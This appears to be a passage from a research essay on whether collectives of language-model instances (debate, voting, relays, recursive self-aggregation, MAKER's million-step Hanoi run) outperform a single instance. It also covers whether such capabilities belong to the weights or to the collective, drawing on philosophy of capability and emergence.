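With only 100 tokens, neither arrangement produced much useful reasoning, so debate's lead at that limit is weak evidence about normal use. At higher limits, the single instance did as well or better on average, usually while thinking less than its limit allowed. Debate was still the most consistent of the five team designs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder question set, compared with 41.9% for a single instance and 45.5% for a single instance prompted to analyse the question at more length.

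### Where discussion came out ahead

One of the nine audited studies has an average result in favor of discussion. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) plots accuracy against computing time for many settings of each method. At comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. These differences come from comparing curves, without matching the methods on each question, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts both as undetermined. But they conflict with his own result for mixture-of-agents. The study's main model had 70 billion parameters and his had 8 billion, which may account for some of the difference, though the study also repeated its comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family as a robustness check.

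Other positive results come from teams of different models. *WISE* (2025) reports that debate within such teams, on problems that combine text and images, gained considerably more than repeated sampling or self-criticism at a similar compute budget. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of one model overturned 42.9%. Models with different training make different mistakes, so one may notice what another missed, which is less likely among copies of the same model.

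A method's inventors also tend to report better results than later testers do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a system by Ke and colleagues that beat its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. The only comparison for *WISE* so far comes from its inventors.

### Teams with an expert

Groups can also fail when one member has the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four instances survival puzzles like the one about the plane crash. One instance also received an expert's assessment of every item. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error in a moon-landing puzzle was 79% larger than the informed instance's error when it worked alone. Telling the teams which instance was the expert didn't help, as their error was still 82% larger than that instance's. The trend was the same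 when all the team members were copies of one model, so differences in context were enough to cause it.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because the other instances tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, so an instance told to push a terrible ranking had little effect.

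Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives percentages of right answers:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Discussion | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Discussion, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
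| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

The paper's headline figure of 6.3 to 41.1% is how far teams using ordinary discussion fall short of the "truth wins" standard in the bottom row, which assumes a perfect selector. The teams were only slightly behind their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They beat it on four when the researchers named the expert for each question, but naming the expert requires knowing which models got the question right.

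Discussion also beat the simple vote on all five benchmarks, and it doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. When one member is much stronger than the rest, the weaker ones can outvote it, and discussion evidently reduces this problem. Identical copies with the same prompt have no stronger member, so they can't benefit from discussion in this way.

### Evidence split between instances

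Discussion could add information if each instance held a different part of the evidence. Psychologists test this in human groups with tasks called *hidden profiles*. Everyone knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also has private facts that together favour the right one. Groups do badly at these tasks because they mostly talk about what everyone already knows.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task for five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to pick the right candidate out of four. Each copy received the same four criteria favoring a decoy, plus two of the six criteria favoring the right candidate.

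| Arrangement | Right answers | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One instance with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of five, evidence split | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30, evidence split | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate of five, evidence split | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Random guessing would get 25% right. Voting does worse because each instance's evidence favours the decoy, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Debate beat a vote that used a similar amount of compute by 17 points. That is a large effect of interaction, though this was a case where interaction was expected to help. The debaters still did worse than chance and worse than debaters who read messages about other questions.

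The instances failed mainly because they did not share their evidence. They mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the tasks. About 79% of opening answers named the decoy, and an instance whose four peers had also named it switched to another answer only 4% of the time. With irrelevant messages, it switched 63% of the time, so those messages helped by breaking up a wrong consensus.

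An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak test of what current models can do, but stronger models have trouble too. Pappu and colleagues mention a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks by Li and colleagues, on which frontier models, much like people, failed to combine scattered facts. In Pappu and colleagues' own hidden-profile task, a student election, teams with the evidence split among their members made errors 66% larger than the expert baseline. When the researchers told the teams which member was the expert on which candidate, the excess fell to 17%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

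A harness can also pool the instances' information itself, rather than leave them to decide what to share. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, spread 16 clues about a 12-option puzzle over several copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each copy transcribed its clues into a fixed format, the harness checked the transcriptions against the originals and collected them in a table, and a final instance answered from the table. The group solved 26% of the puzzles when three copies held two clues each, and all of them when four copies held four different clues each, so that the table contained all 16. It scored 58 points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without such a table.

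So copies can pool evidence almost perfectly if they don't have to decide what to share. But in Han's puzzles and the hidden profiles, the experimenters split up evidence that would easily have fitted into one context. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, a single instance that had all the evidence got 92.5% right. Pooling is more useful when no single instance could have read everything, or when the instances discover different things as they work.

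## Can instances that build on each other's partial work finish what none finishes alone?

Some tasks are too long for a single context, and others need several good ideas that rarely appear in the same attempt. Copies of a model can handle a long task as a *relay*, in which each instance does a few steps and leaves a summary for the next one, which starts with an otherwise empty context. For the other kind of task, they can use *recombination*, in which an instance reads several earlier attempts and writes a new one from their best parts. In principle, either method could produce a result that no single attempt contains, whereas voting or running a test suite can only select from existing answers.

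### What a relay gains and loses

Language models often make more mistakes as their contexts fill up. A fresh instance avoids this, but it has only a summary of the earlier work. Anchan and Sen weigh these two drawbacks against each other. Their example is a ledger whose transactions a model processes one by one, where a single mistake makes the result wrong.

They write the chance of getting a transaction right as $e^{-g(c)}$, where *c* is the number of tokens in the context and

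$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$$

The task statement takes up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. An instance that works straight through the ledger gets the first transaction wrong 0.9% of the time, the 22nd 5% of the time and the 100th 19% of the time. The values of *g* for all 100 transactions add up to 10.8, so the chance that the whole ledger is right is $e^{-10.8}$, or about 0.002%.

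Now suppose each instance handles five transactions and then leaves a 300-token summary. Information missing from the summary adds 0.02 to the total at each handoff, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The first instance contributes 0.065, and each of the other 19 contributes 0.0725 plus 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 1.82, so the relay gets the whole ledger right 16% of the time. We would need about 8,600 independent continuous runs to have the same chance of getting at least one correct ledger.

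| Transactions per instance | Handoffs | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Very short turns lose too much in handoffs, and very long ones let the context fill up again. For long tasks, Anchan and Sen show that the best number of steps per instance is roughly $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, where *h* is the loss per handoff, *λ* is how much *g* rises with each token, and *k* is the number of tokens per step. Here the formula gives about 4.5 steps per instance.

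Tran and Kiela's theorem, which favours a single instance, assumes that a longer context does no harm. Under that assumption, handoffs could only hurt, so one continuous run would do at least as well as any relay. Even with the numbers above, a relay that changes instances after every transaction does worse than one continuous run on ledgers with fewer than 22 transactions. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and didn't measure them, so the 16% illustrates how the two effects interact and isn't a forecast for any real system.

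### Ledgers with a real model

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a low reasoning setting. They first put irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no prose and 6.0% wrong with about 63,000 tokens of it. But the extra text made the model worse at following instructions, as the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. So a relay would hardly have improved the arithmetic, though it might have helped with the format.

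Their ledger task depended much more on the context. Some transactions reversed an earlier deposit or released money held earlier, and identified it only by a number, so the instance had to find the amount further up. The error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context held under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it held over 36,000. In the relay, each instance processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the money still on hold and the last twelve transactions. These are the results for 100 ledgers of each length:

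| Transactions | Final balance right, one run | Final balance right, relay | Tokens written, one run | Tokens written, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

On the shortest ledgers, the relay wrote twice as many tokens as the continuous run. With a perfect selector, two continuous runs might have got up to 74% right, so independent attempts could rival the relay for about the same number of written tokens, though real ledgers don't come with a perfect selector. The relay's advantage is much clearer on the longest ledgers. Both methods wrote about the same amount, but the continuous run read ten times as many tokens as the relay, because it reread its growing context at every step, and it never got the final balance right.

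Anchan and Sen also used the measured costs to predict how often each method would succeed, on a measure that leaves out errors in percentage fees. The predictions were within nine percentage points at every length. That is a good fit, but they weren't true forecasts, because Anchan and Sen settled parts of the analysis after all the runs had finished. They also calculated that the crossover comes at about ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but they didn't test this, as their shortest ledger had 20. The results come from one model and one kind of task.

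### One instance that clears its own context

A single instance could run a relay like this by writing itself a note, clearing its context and carrying on from the note. It would make the same calls with the same text, so it would succeed just as often. The whole relay therefore counts as a single thread under the definition in PACE.

Anchan and Sen accept this. In their calculations, an instance that resets its context between parts of a job counts as a relay, and they cite a system by Sun and colleagues that handles long tasks this way. The ledger experiment therefore shows that several short contexts can beat one long context, but not that several instances can beat one instance that manages its context well.

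Extra instances increase throughput when a job has separate branches that they can work on in parallel. They can also attempt the same step independently, which lets the harness catch an error before the next instance builds on it.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had instances build on each other's partial work on a very large scale. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which can be done in 63 moves or fewer, but almost never with many more.

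Each instance in MAKER made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the disks' current positions, and the instance replied with the next move and the new positions. Every instance was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Several instances answered each step independently, and the harness accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer.

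Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. The probability that the right answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The error rate per step was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
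|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The first row also shows why ordinary repeated sampling can't work here. If each complete attempt has one chance in 10⁴⁵⁶ of being right, even a perfect selector will never have a right one to choose. In MAKER, instances instead vote on each move, and later instances continue from the winning move. This works because the right move is nearly always the most common answer, and because an error that loses the vote doesn't affect later moves.

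The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In a check on 10,000 random steps, two runs never went wrong on the same step. During the full run, though, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues had the harness discard answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

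Handoffs in MAKER lose almost no information, because the next instance needs only the positions of the disks. Anchan and Sen calculate that a task of this length allows a loss of only about one in a million per handoff. Few jobs have a state that can be fully described in a few lines. A summary of a half-finished legal argument, for example, will nearly always leave something out.

The experimenters made the task easy to divide by defining a step as one move and putting the strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and make the only other legal move in between. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could follow this rule perfectly. They wanted to find out how reliably language models can carry out a plan, and they treat finding a plan as a separate ability. Clearing the context also works as well here as it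 did for the ledgers, because a harness that called one instance repeatedly, with an empty context each time, and counted the votes would make the same million moves.

A smaller experiment in the same paper left more of the planning to the model. To multiply two large numbers, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split the problem in two, voted on the proposals, split the parts again and voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But Meyerson and colleagues compared it with a single agent, not with a vote over equally many complete attempts, so the result doesn't show how much the splitting contributed.

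### Plans by people and plans by software

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can find a good division of labour. It evaluated six frameworks that automatically design or choose a team of instances for a task. The baseline was a majority vote over five independent attempts by the same model. The tasks covered graduate-level science questions, advanced mathematics, software bugs and research questions that require searching a large set of documents.

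The vote did better almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was the mathematics test, where some frameworks clearly helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the automatic designs were effectively votes. The AFlow framework, for example, produced 14 final designs, seven of which just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In another framework, DyLAN, copies of GPT-5 all agreed from the start in over 90% of cases, so they had little to discuss.

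The questions in these tests may divide too poorly to suit teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that divides well. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies, along with the trades of several investors. The task is to find the dates on which each investor could reach a target profit or loss, then name the investor who reached it first or last. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 percentage points over the vote, at up to five times the cost.

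Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a team themselves. One instance converts the problem into a fixed format. For each investor, a second instance finds the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations using only that extract. A Python program starts these jobs and compares the results. GPT-5 scored 96.5% with this design, up from 57.0% with the vote. According to Anchan and Sen, who cite the full results, this cost only about 16% more. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, while the older GPT-4o only went from 22.1% to 22.6%. Short contexts can't help much if the model often gets even the short pieces wrong.

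The jump from 57.0% to 96.5% combines several changes. The instances had shorter contexts, experts had worked out the plan, and ordinary code handled the coordination and final comparison, so the instances couldn't make mistakes there. A vote over five unguided attempts doesn't measure how much each change contributed. Testing that would require giving a single instance the same plan and Python program, first with one long context and then with a cleared context for each step. The second version would make the same calls as the team, so it should score about the same but take longer.

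### A right answer from wrong attempts

The case for recombination can be made with simple arithmetic. Suppose that a proof has two halves, and that an attempt gets each half right 10% of the time, independently. A whole attempt is right 1% of the time, so ten attempts include at least one correct proof 9.6% of the time. But the chance that both halves appear somewhere among the ten is much higher:

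$$(1-0.9^{10})^2 \approx 0.42$$

An instance that could recognise the correct halves of different attempts and join them would succeed 42% of the time, usually by combining attempts that were each wrong overall.

That instance has to read all ten attempts, which also takes computation. If the prompt and each attempt are equally long, the final call uses as much computation as six fresh attempts, for a total of sixteen. Sixteen independent attempts would include a correct proof 15% of the time, so recombination still does much better. But this advantage depends on the instance recognising the good halves. If it picked halves at random, it would be right 1% of the time, as often as a fresh attempt.

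Combining partial work can matter even more if no single attempt can fit both halves of a solution. No number of independent attempts would then solve the problem. The last 20 of the hundred problems could be of this kind.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general method. The harness starts with a pool of independent attempts. It fills each place in a new pool by picking a few attempts at random and prompting an instance to write a better one from them. After several rounds, it returns a random attempt from the last pool. The method uses no tests or other outside feedback. Venkatraman and colleagues reason that an attempt with a wrong answer may still contain correct steps that a later attempt can reuse.

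On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the method raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3%. The pool held 16 attempts, each new attempt drew on four old ones, and the process ran for ten steps. It therefore used about 160 attempts per puzzle, compared with one for the baseline, so the increase alone doesn't show that recombining attempts helped. Venkatraman and colleagues also report that the method beat purely parallel and purely sequential methods on tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge.

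Accuracy can improve without the instances assembling right answers from wrong attempts. If one of the four attempts an instance reads is already right, the instance only has to recognise and copy it, which is selection. A cleaner test would use only the problems on which every attempt in the starting pool is wrong, and check whether recombination solves more of them than fresh attempts do with the same amount of compute.

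### Copies that settle too early

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test. It measures coverage, counting the attempts from every stage, and compares five pools of 12 attempts from recursive self-aggregation with 60 independent attempts. This slightly favours recombination, which uses more tokens because its prompts also include earlier attempts.

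They argue that nobody has yet shown that methods of this kind, using a single off-the-shelf model, reach answers that independent sampling doesn't. The gains that Venkatraman and colleagues report are compatible with this, because recombination may improve accuracy by making a right answer common once some attempt has found it. Recombination raises coverage only if it finds right answers that the independent attempts would have missed.

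Rance and colleagues think that these methods get stuck. After a few rounds, a run often reaches a set of similar answers that it is unlikely to leave, which they call an *attractor*. They looked for attractors in three methods, using three models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. The table gives averages over the nine combinations for each method:

| Method | Runs stuck within four rounds | Pairs of stuck runs in which only one has nothing but wrong answers |
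|---|---|---|
| One instance summarises its last answer and tries again | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| One instance criticises its last answer and revises it | 45.1% | 17.4% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 72.6% | 9.7% |

Recombination got stuck in fewer rounds, but it makes 48 attempts in four rounds, while the other methods make four. Its runs also ended differently less often (last column), perhaps because a larger pool depends less on one lucky or unlucky start. If one run reaches a right answer and another settles on wrong ones, the model could have solved the problem and the second run stopped exploring too soon. From such pairs, Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping the bad attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

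Switching to a different model partway through lowered the share of stuck runs by an average of 21.2 percentage points, and the mixed runs found 3.3 percentage points more right answers than independent sampling. So instances can reach new answers by building on earlier work, but the clearest evidence comes from instances with different weights. Identical copies may find the same wrong answers convincing, in which case rereading one another's work won't help them get unstuck.

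Instances can also pass on errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a programming test in which gpt-oss-20b occasionally tried to call a tool when it should have written a complete program. These faulty replies became more common over successive rounds of recursive self-aggregation on one problem, and larger pools made the effect worse.

Copying can spread a fault quickly. Suppose that 5% of the attempts in a pool share a fault, and that each instance reads four of them at random before writing a new attempt, copying the fault whenever it sees it. The fault would then appear in 19% of attempts after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. A rare right answer could spread just as quickly if the instances always recognised it, so recombination increases both the benefit of good judgement and the harm of poor judgement. In the experiment, scoring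 the attempts after each round and passing on only the better half limited the damage.

### One instance that revises its own drafts

A lone instance can also improve its work by rereading it. In recursive self-aggregation, this corresponds to letting each new attempt read only one earlier attempt. Venkatraman and colleagues found that reading just two works significantly better. So an instance that only revises its latest draft does worse, presumably because it never sees a different approach.

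But a single instance could also write ten drafts, clearing its context before each one, and then read them all together. It would again make the same calls as the collective, so although it would take longer, its drafts would be just as independent and its final answer just as good. The benefit comes from comparing independent drafts, whether many instances write them or one instance writes them in stages. Whether an instance that clears its context still counts as one instance matters mainly for deciding what has the capability.

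Counting votes usually isn't possible when the results are programs or essays. For these tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing systems that use many rounds of exchange with a simpler baseline, in which a single call reads several independent attempts and gives the final answer, using the same total number of tokens. If the longer collaboration doesn't do better, one round of reading was enough.

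Training can improve recombination as well. Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at combining earlier attempts. When they added training examples in which the model had to read several attempts and then write a correct solution, results improved significantly. The skill of combining attempts is therefore partly in the weights, so a single copy of the trained model has it too.

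### Feedback from outside

Many systems that build on earlier attempts also run tests on them. Venkatraman and colleagues contrast their method with systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model keeps proposing changes to programs and an external evaluator scores the results. Such a system can improve both because its instances read earlier attempts and because they get information from the evaluator that wasn't in the prompt.

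The second effect can be very large. In the earlier ten-step example, the model gets each step right 25% of the time, so a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If a checker marks each step right or wrong before the model continues, the model needs about four tries per step, or 40 in all, which is as much text as four complete attempts. One instance can do this alone. A vote might not replace the checker, because at 25% the right step may not be the most common answer.

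Carlini's compiler project depended heavily on task-specific feedback, since its instances had test results as well as one another's code. Rance and colleagues left out such feedback, so their finding that copies of one model get stuck doesn't cover projects like Carlini's. A failed test might push a run out of a bad attractor.

An experiment that measures what instances gain from one another would have to give the same number of test runs to three systems: a set of instances that work independently, one instance that revises its own work, and a collective whose instances read one another's attempts. If only the collective could use the tests, its lead might come entirely from the tests.

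## What would make a capability belong to the collective and not to the weights?

On the longest ledgers that Anchan and Sen tested, the relay got the final balance right 10% of the time and a single continuous run never did. One person might credit the weights, because they produced every step, while another might credit the relay, because no instance got to the right balance without the notes. They could agree on every score and still disagree about what it takes to have a capability.

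### The case for the weights

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from human abilities. If Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room, we wouldn't conclude that he has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin likewise separate what a model can do from how well it does under particular *background conditions*. For a language model, these include the prompt, the method of sampling tokens and any other software around the model. The model itself is only the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one, and its weights and architecture determine that function.

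On a simple definition, a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under some background conditions. Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes, such as those of a program that picks tokens at random. How reliable the model must be depends on the task, and for something like producing hate speech, a single success may be worrying enough. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners use this definition and that it is too generous. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

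They therefore count only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such outputs reliably succeed. They call producing such an output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. One way to test for trying is to change the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" shouldn't. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how often the rest are right.

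Harding and Sharadin's view makes a strong case for crediting the weights with what a collective of copies does. They let a prompt come from any procedure, and a message from another instance is part of the prompt for the instance that receives it. Better prompts and sampling methods often raise a model's scores, and Harding and Sharadin take these gains to come from abilities the model already had. A draft from another copy might also bring out an existing ability, in which case the harness would only provide good conditions for the model to use it.

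The added condition also rules out cases where one instance gives another the finished answer and the second only has to copy it. An evaluator can check for this by changing the answer in the message but not the question. If the second instance's answer changes too, it probably copied the answer rather than solving the question. The weights might still have the ability, since the first instance found the answer, but the evidence for that would be the first instance's attempt.

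The account treats additions and restrictions differently, which is a weakness. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful reply. The model and filter together can't produce such replies, but the model keeps the underlying ability. Suppose instead that a harness adds a calculator, and the model and calculator together reliably multiply twenty-digit numbers. There are then background conditions under which the outputs are right and vary with the numbers as they should, so the definition seems to credit the model with the multiplication. To avoid that result, the calculator would have to count as part of what is being tested.

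### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin admit that drawing the boundary around the weights is largely a convention. They count a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. Evaluators vary prompts and sampling methods, so these are background conditions. But when software chains calls to a model in complex ways, they suggest treating the software as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model.

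Even on this account, a collective can have a capability that a bare model with the same weights lacks, because the collective may be a model in its own right. MAKER is a plausible example. It solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with over a million moves by taking several votes on each move, and it would be a stretch to treat all that machinery as merely a favorable condition for the model to work in, like good lighting.

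Harding and Sharadin don't say how complex a chain has to be. Five samples and a vote look like a sampling method, while five instances that revise one another's drafts for ten rounds look more like an architecture, with many arrangements in between. The rule about fixed features doesn't settle these cases either. Under that rule, debate counts as part of the model if a laboratory always tests it inside the same debate harness, but as a background condition if another laboratory tries several harnesses, even when both run identical software.

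A defender could reply that the laboratories have only given names to different things, and that they would agree about what each thing can do. I think this reply works, but it makes whether the weights have the capability partly a question about naming.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with a model that couldn't write it by itself. One could likewise describe a collective as solving a problem by using the model many times. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two kinds of ability for other work.

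### Sums and organised wholes

In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1997) calls a property of a system *emergent* if it depends on how the system's parts are organised. One of his examples is an electronic oscillator, which needs an inductance, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these behaves like an oscillator alone, but they oscillate when connected in the right circuit, and an engineer can calculate the frequency from the properties of the parts. On this view, an emergent property can still be completely explained in terms of the parts.

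The opposite of an emergent property is a mere *aggregate*. Wimsatt gives four conditions for one:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces leaves it unchanged.
- The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions. The total mass of a pile of bricks is the sum of the bricks' masses, even after someone shuffles the pile, divides it and puts it back together. Volume does not meet them all, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved. Very few properties meet the conditions for every possible way of dividing a system into parts.

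The parts of an aggregate can combine by a rule other than addition. If several amplifiers are connected in series and each multiplies the signal by a fixed factor, the total amplification is the product of those factors, whatever the order. But if an engineer rewires some of them in parallel, the total depends on which amplifier goes where. The total therefore looks like an aggregate only when all the arrangements considered are in series.

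How the conditions apply to copies of a model depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are copies of the weights, swapping two of them never changes anything, because they are identical. The conditions are more informative if each part is an instance together with its context, including its instructions and the messages it has read.

Wimsatt also uses the biologist Richard Levins's idea of a *composed* system, such as an electronic circuit. Researchers can study how each part of such a system responds in isolation, and the connections between the parts determine the rest of the system's behavior. A collective of copies fits this description well, because messages change what an instance reads but not its weights.

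### Four collectives under Wimsatt's conditions

Suppose ten instances translate different books, and the property is the total number of pages they translate in a day. The total doesn't depend on which instance takes which book, or on how we group the instances before adding up their pages. If the instances don't interfere with one another, the total meets all four conditions. (In Cursor's early system, where agents waited for one another's locks, total output failed the last condition.) *The Material Mind*, a book on emergence, gives a similar example. Only the whole person weighs 70 kg, but that weight is the same kind of property as the weights of the parts.

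The result changes if the property is whether the group meets a deadline. If each instance translates 100 pages a day, three can finish a 300-page book in a day but two can't. Wimsatt notes that thresholds like this violate the condition on size, the condition on interaction, or both. So the same three instances can form an aggregate for one property but not for another.

With repeated attempts and a perfect selector, a collective succeeds if the first attempt is right, or the second, or any later one. Wimsatt accepts "or" as a possible combining rule. The order and grouping of the attempts don't matter. The result for ten attempts follows from the result for nine and the outcome of the tenth, and no attempt influences another. By these criteria the best of *n* is an aggregate, even though ten attempts raise the chance of success on a hard problem from 10% to 65%. Anyone who accepts "or"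 as a combining rule has already accepted that a second success adds nothing after a first, so they can't object that the attempts therefore don't contribute separately.

A majority vote is different. Suppose four of nine instances give the right answer and five give the same wrong one. The wrong answer wins. Now suppose the harness divides the same nine answers into three groups, holds a vote in each and then counts the groups:

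| Group | Answers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, wrong | right |
| 2 | right, right, wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong, wrong, wrong | wrong |

The right answer now wins by two groups to one. But regrouping usually makes the vote less accurate. If each instance is independently right 60% of the time, a single vote among nine is right 73.3% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the vote in groups.

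The vote also fails the condition on size. If we know only which answer is ahead, we can't tell whether one more vote would produce a tie. It fails the last condition too, because whether one instance's vote changes the result depends on the other votes. Yet none of the nine instances has read anything another wrote, so a collective can fail Wimsatt's conditions without any communication. The number of right answers is an ordinary sum, and the harness turns this sum into a winner.

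The relay isn't an aggregate, although its equation looks like one. Anchan and Sen calculate the chance that the whole ledger is right by multiplying the chances for the separate turns, just as total amplification is a product. But Wimsatt warns that one also has to check the assumptions behind an equation. Here, the chance for each turn after the first assumes that the instance has received a note from the turn before. If the harness swapped the third and fourth turns, the fourth instance would start without the information it needs. Regrouping the transactions also matters, since turns of five gave a 16% chance of success and one turn of 100 gave 0.002%. Removing an instance leaves a gap in the ledger.

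| Property | Swapping parts | Changing their number | Regrouping | No interaction | Do instances communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | passes | passes | passes | passes | no |
| At least one right attempt | passes | passes | passes | passes | no |
| Right answer by majority vote | passes | fails | fails | fails | no |
| Right balance from a relay | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |

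Someone who attributes a capability to organisation can therefore say that the ability to finish a long ledger belongs to the relay in the same sense that the ability to oscillate belongs to the circuit. But a single instance that clears its own context has the same organisation, so this ability doesn't require several instances.

### What people can do together

People often say that groups have abilities. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, describe one soldier who can use GPS targeting equipment and another who can operate surface-to-air missiles. Together, they can engage enemy aircraft. Beverley and colleagues treat a capability as a kind of disposition, which something can have without exercising it, as an apple can float even when it isn't in water. Groups can have capabilities too, and new ones may arise from how a group is set up.

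Harding and Sharadin also propose a test for whether a disposition belongs to a thing or depends on its circumstances. A thing can gain or lose a disposition of its own only by changing physically. Steel can't lose its ability to cut softer metal unless the steel changes, but an assistant professor can gain tenure without changing physically, when somebody signs a document. Suppose a programmer rewires a harness so that copies pass notes to one another, and the collective can now finish long ledgers. The weights haven't changed, so by this test they have gained no disposition of their own. Harding and Sharadin could answer that the weights had the ability all along and the old harness didn't bring it out.

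Beverley and colleagues use a classification that puts copyable patterns, such as digital blueprints, in a different category from the material things that have dispositions. A file of weights seems to be such a pattern, and if so, only the machines that run it could have capabilities. Harding and Sharadin accept that hardware does the computing, but they ascribe abilities to the weights and architecture because people rarely care which chips a model runs on.

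Logicians have made the idea of group ability more exact. Marc Pauly's coalition logic, published in 2002, describes what groups can bring about no matter what everyone else does. We can write $[A]\varphi$ for "group *A* can make sure that $\varphi$ happens". If groups *A* and *B* have no members in common, then

$$[A]\varphi \land [B]\psi \rightarrow [A\cup B](\varphi\land\psi)$$

If two separate groups can each secure a result, the combined group can secure both, because each half can do what it would have done anyway. Dividing up work requires only this. But the combined group can sometimes secure a result that isn't just the sum of what each half can secure separately. If a vault opens only when two clerks turn their keys, the pair can make sure it opens, but neither clerk can do so alone.

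Coalition logic deals with guarantees, while a language model succeeds with some probability. This difference matters even when instances simply divide the work. Suppose "can" means succeeding at least 95% of the time. Two instances each write half of a program, and each half works 96% of the time. If the failures are independent, both halves work only about 92% of the time, so by that standard the pair can't write the program even though each instance can write its half.

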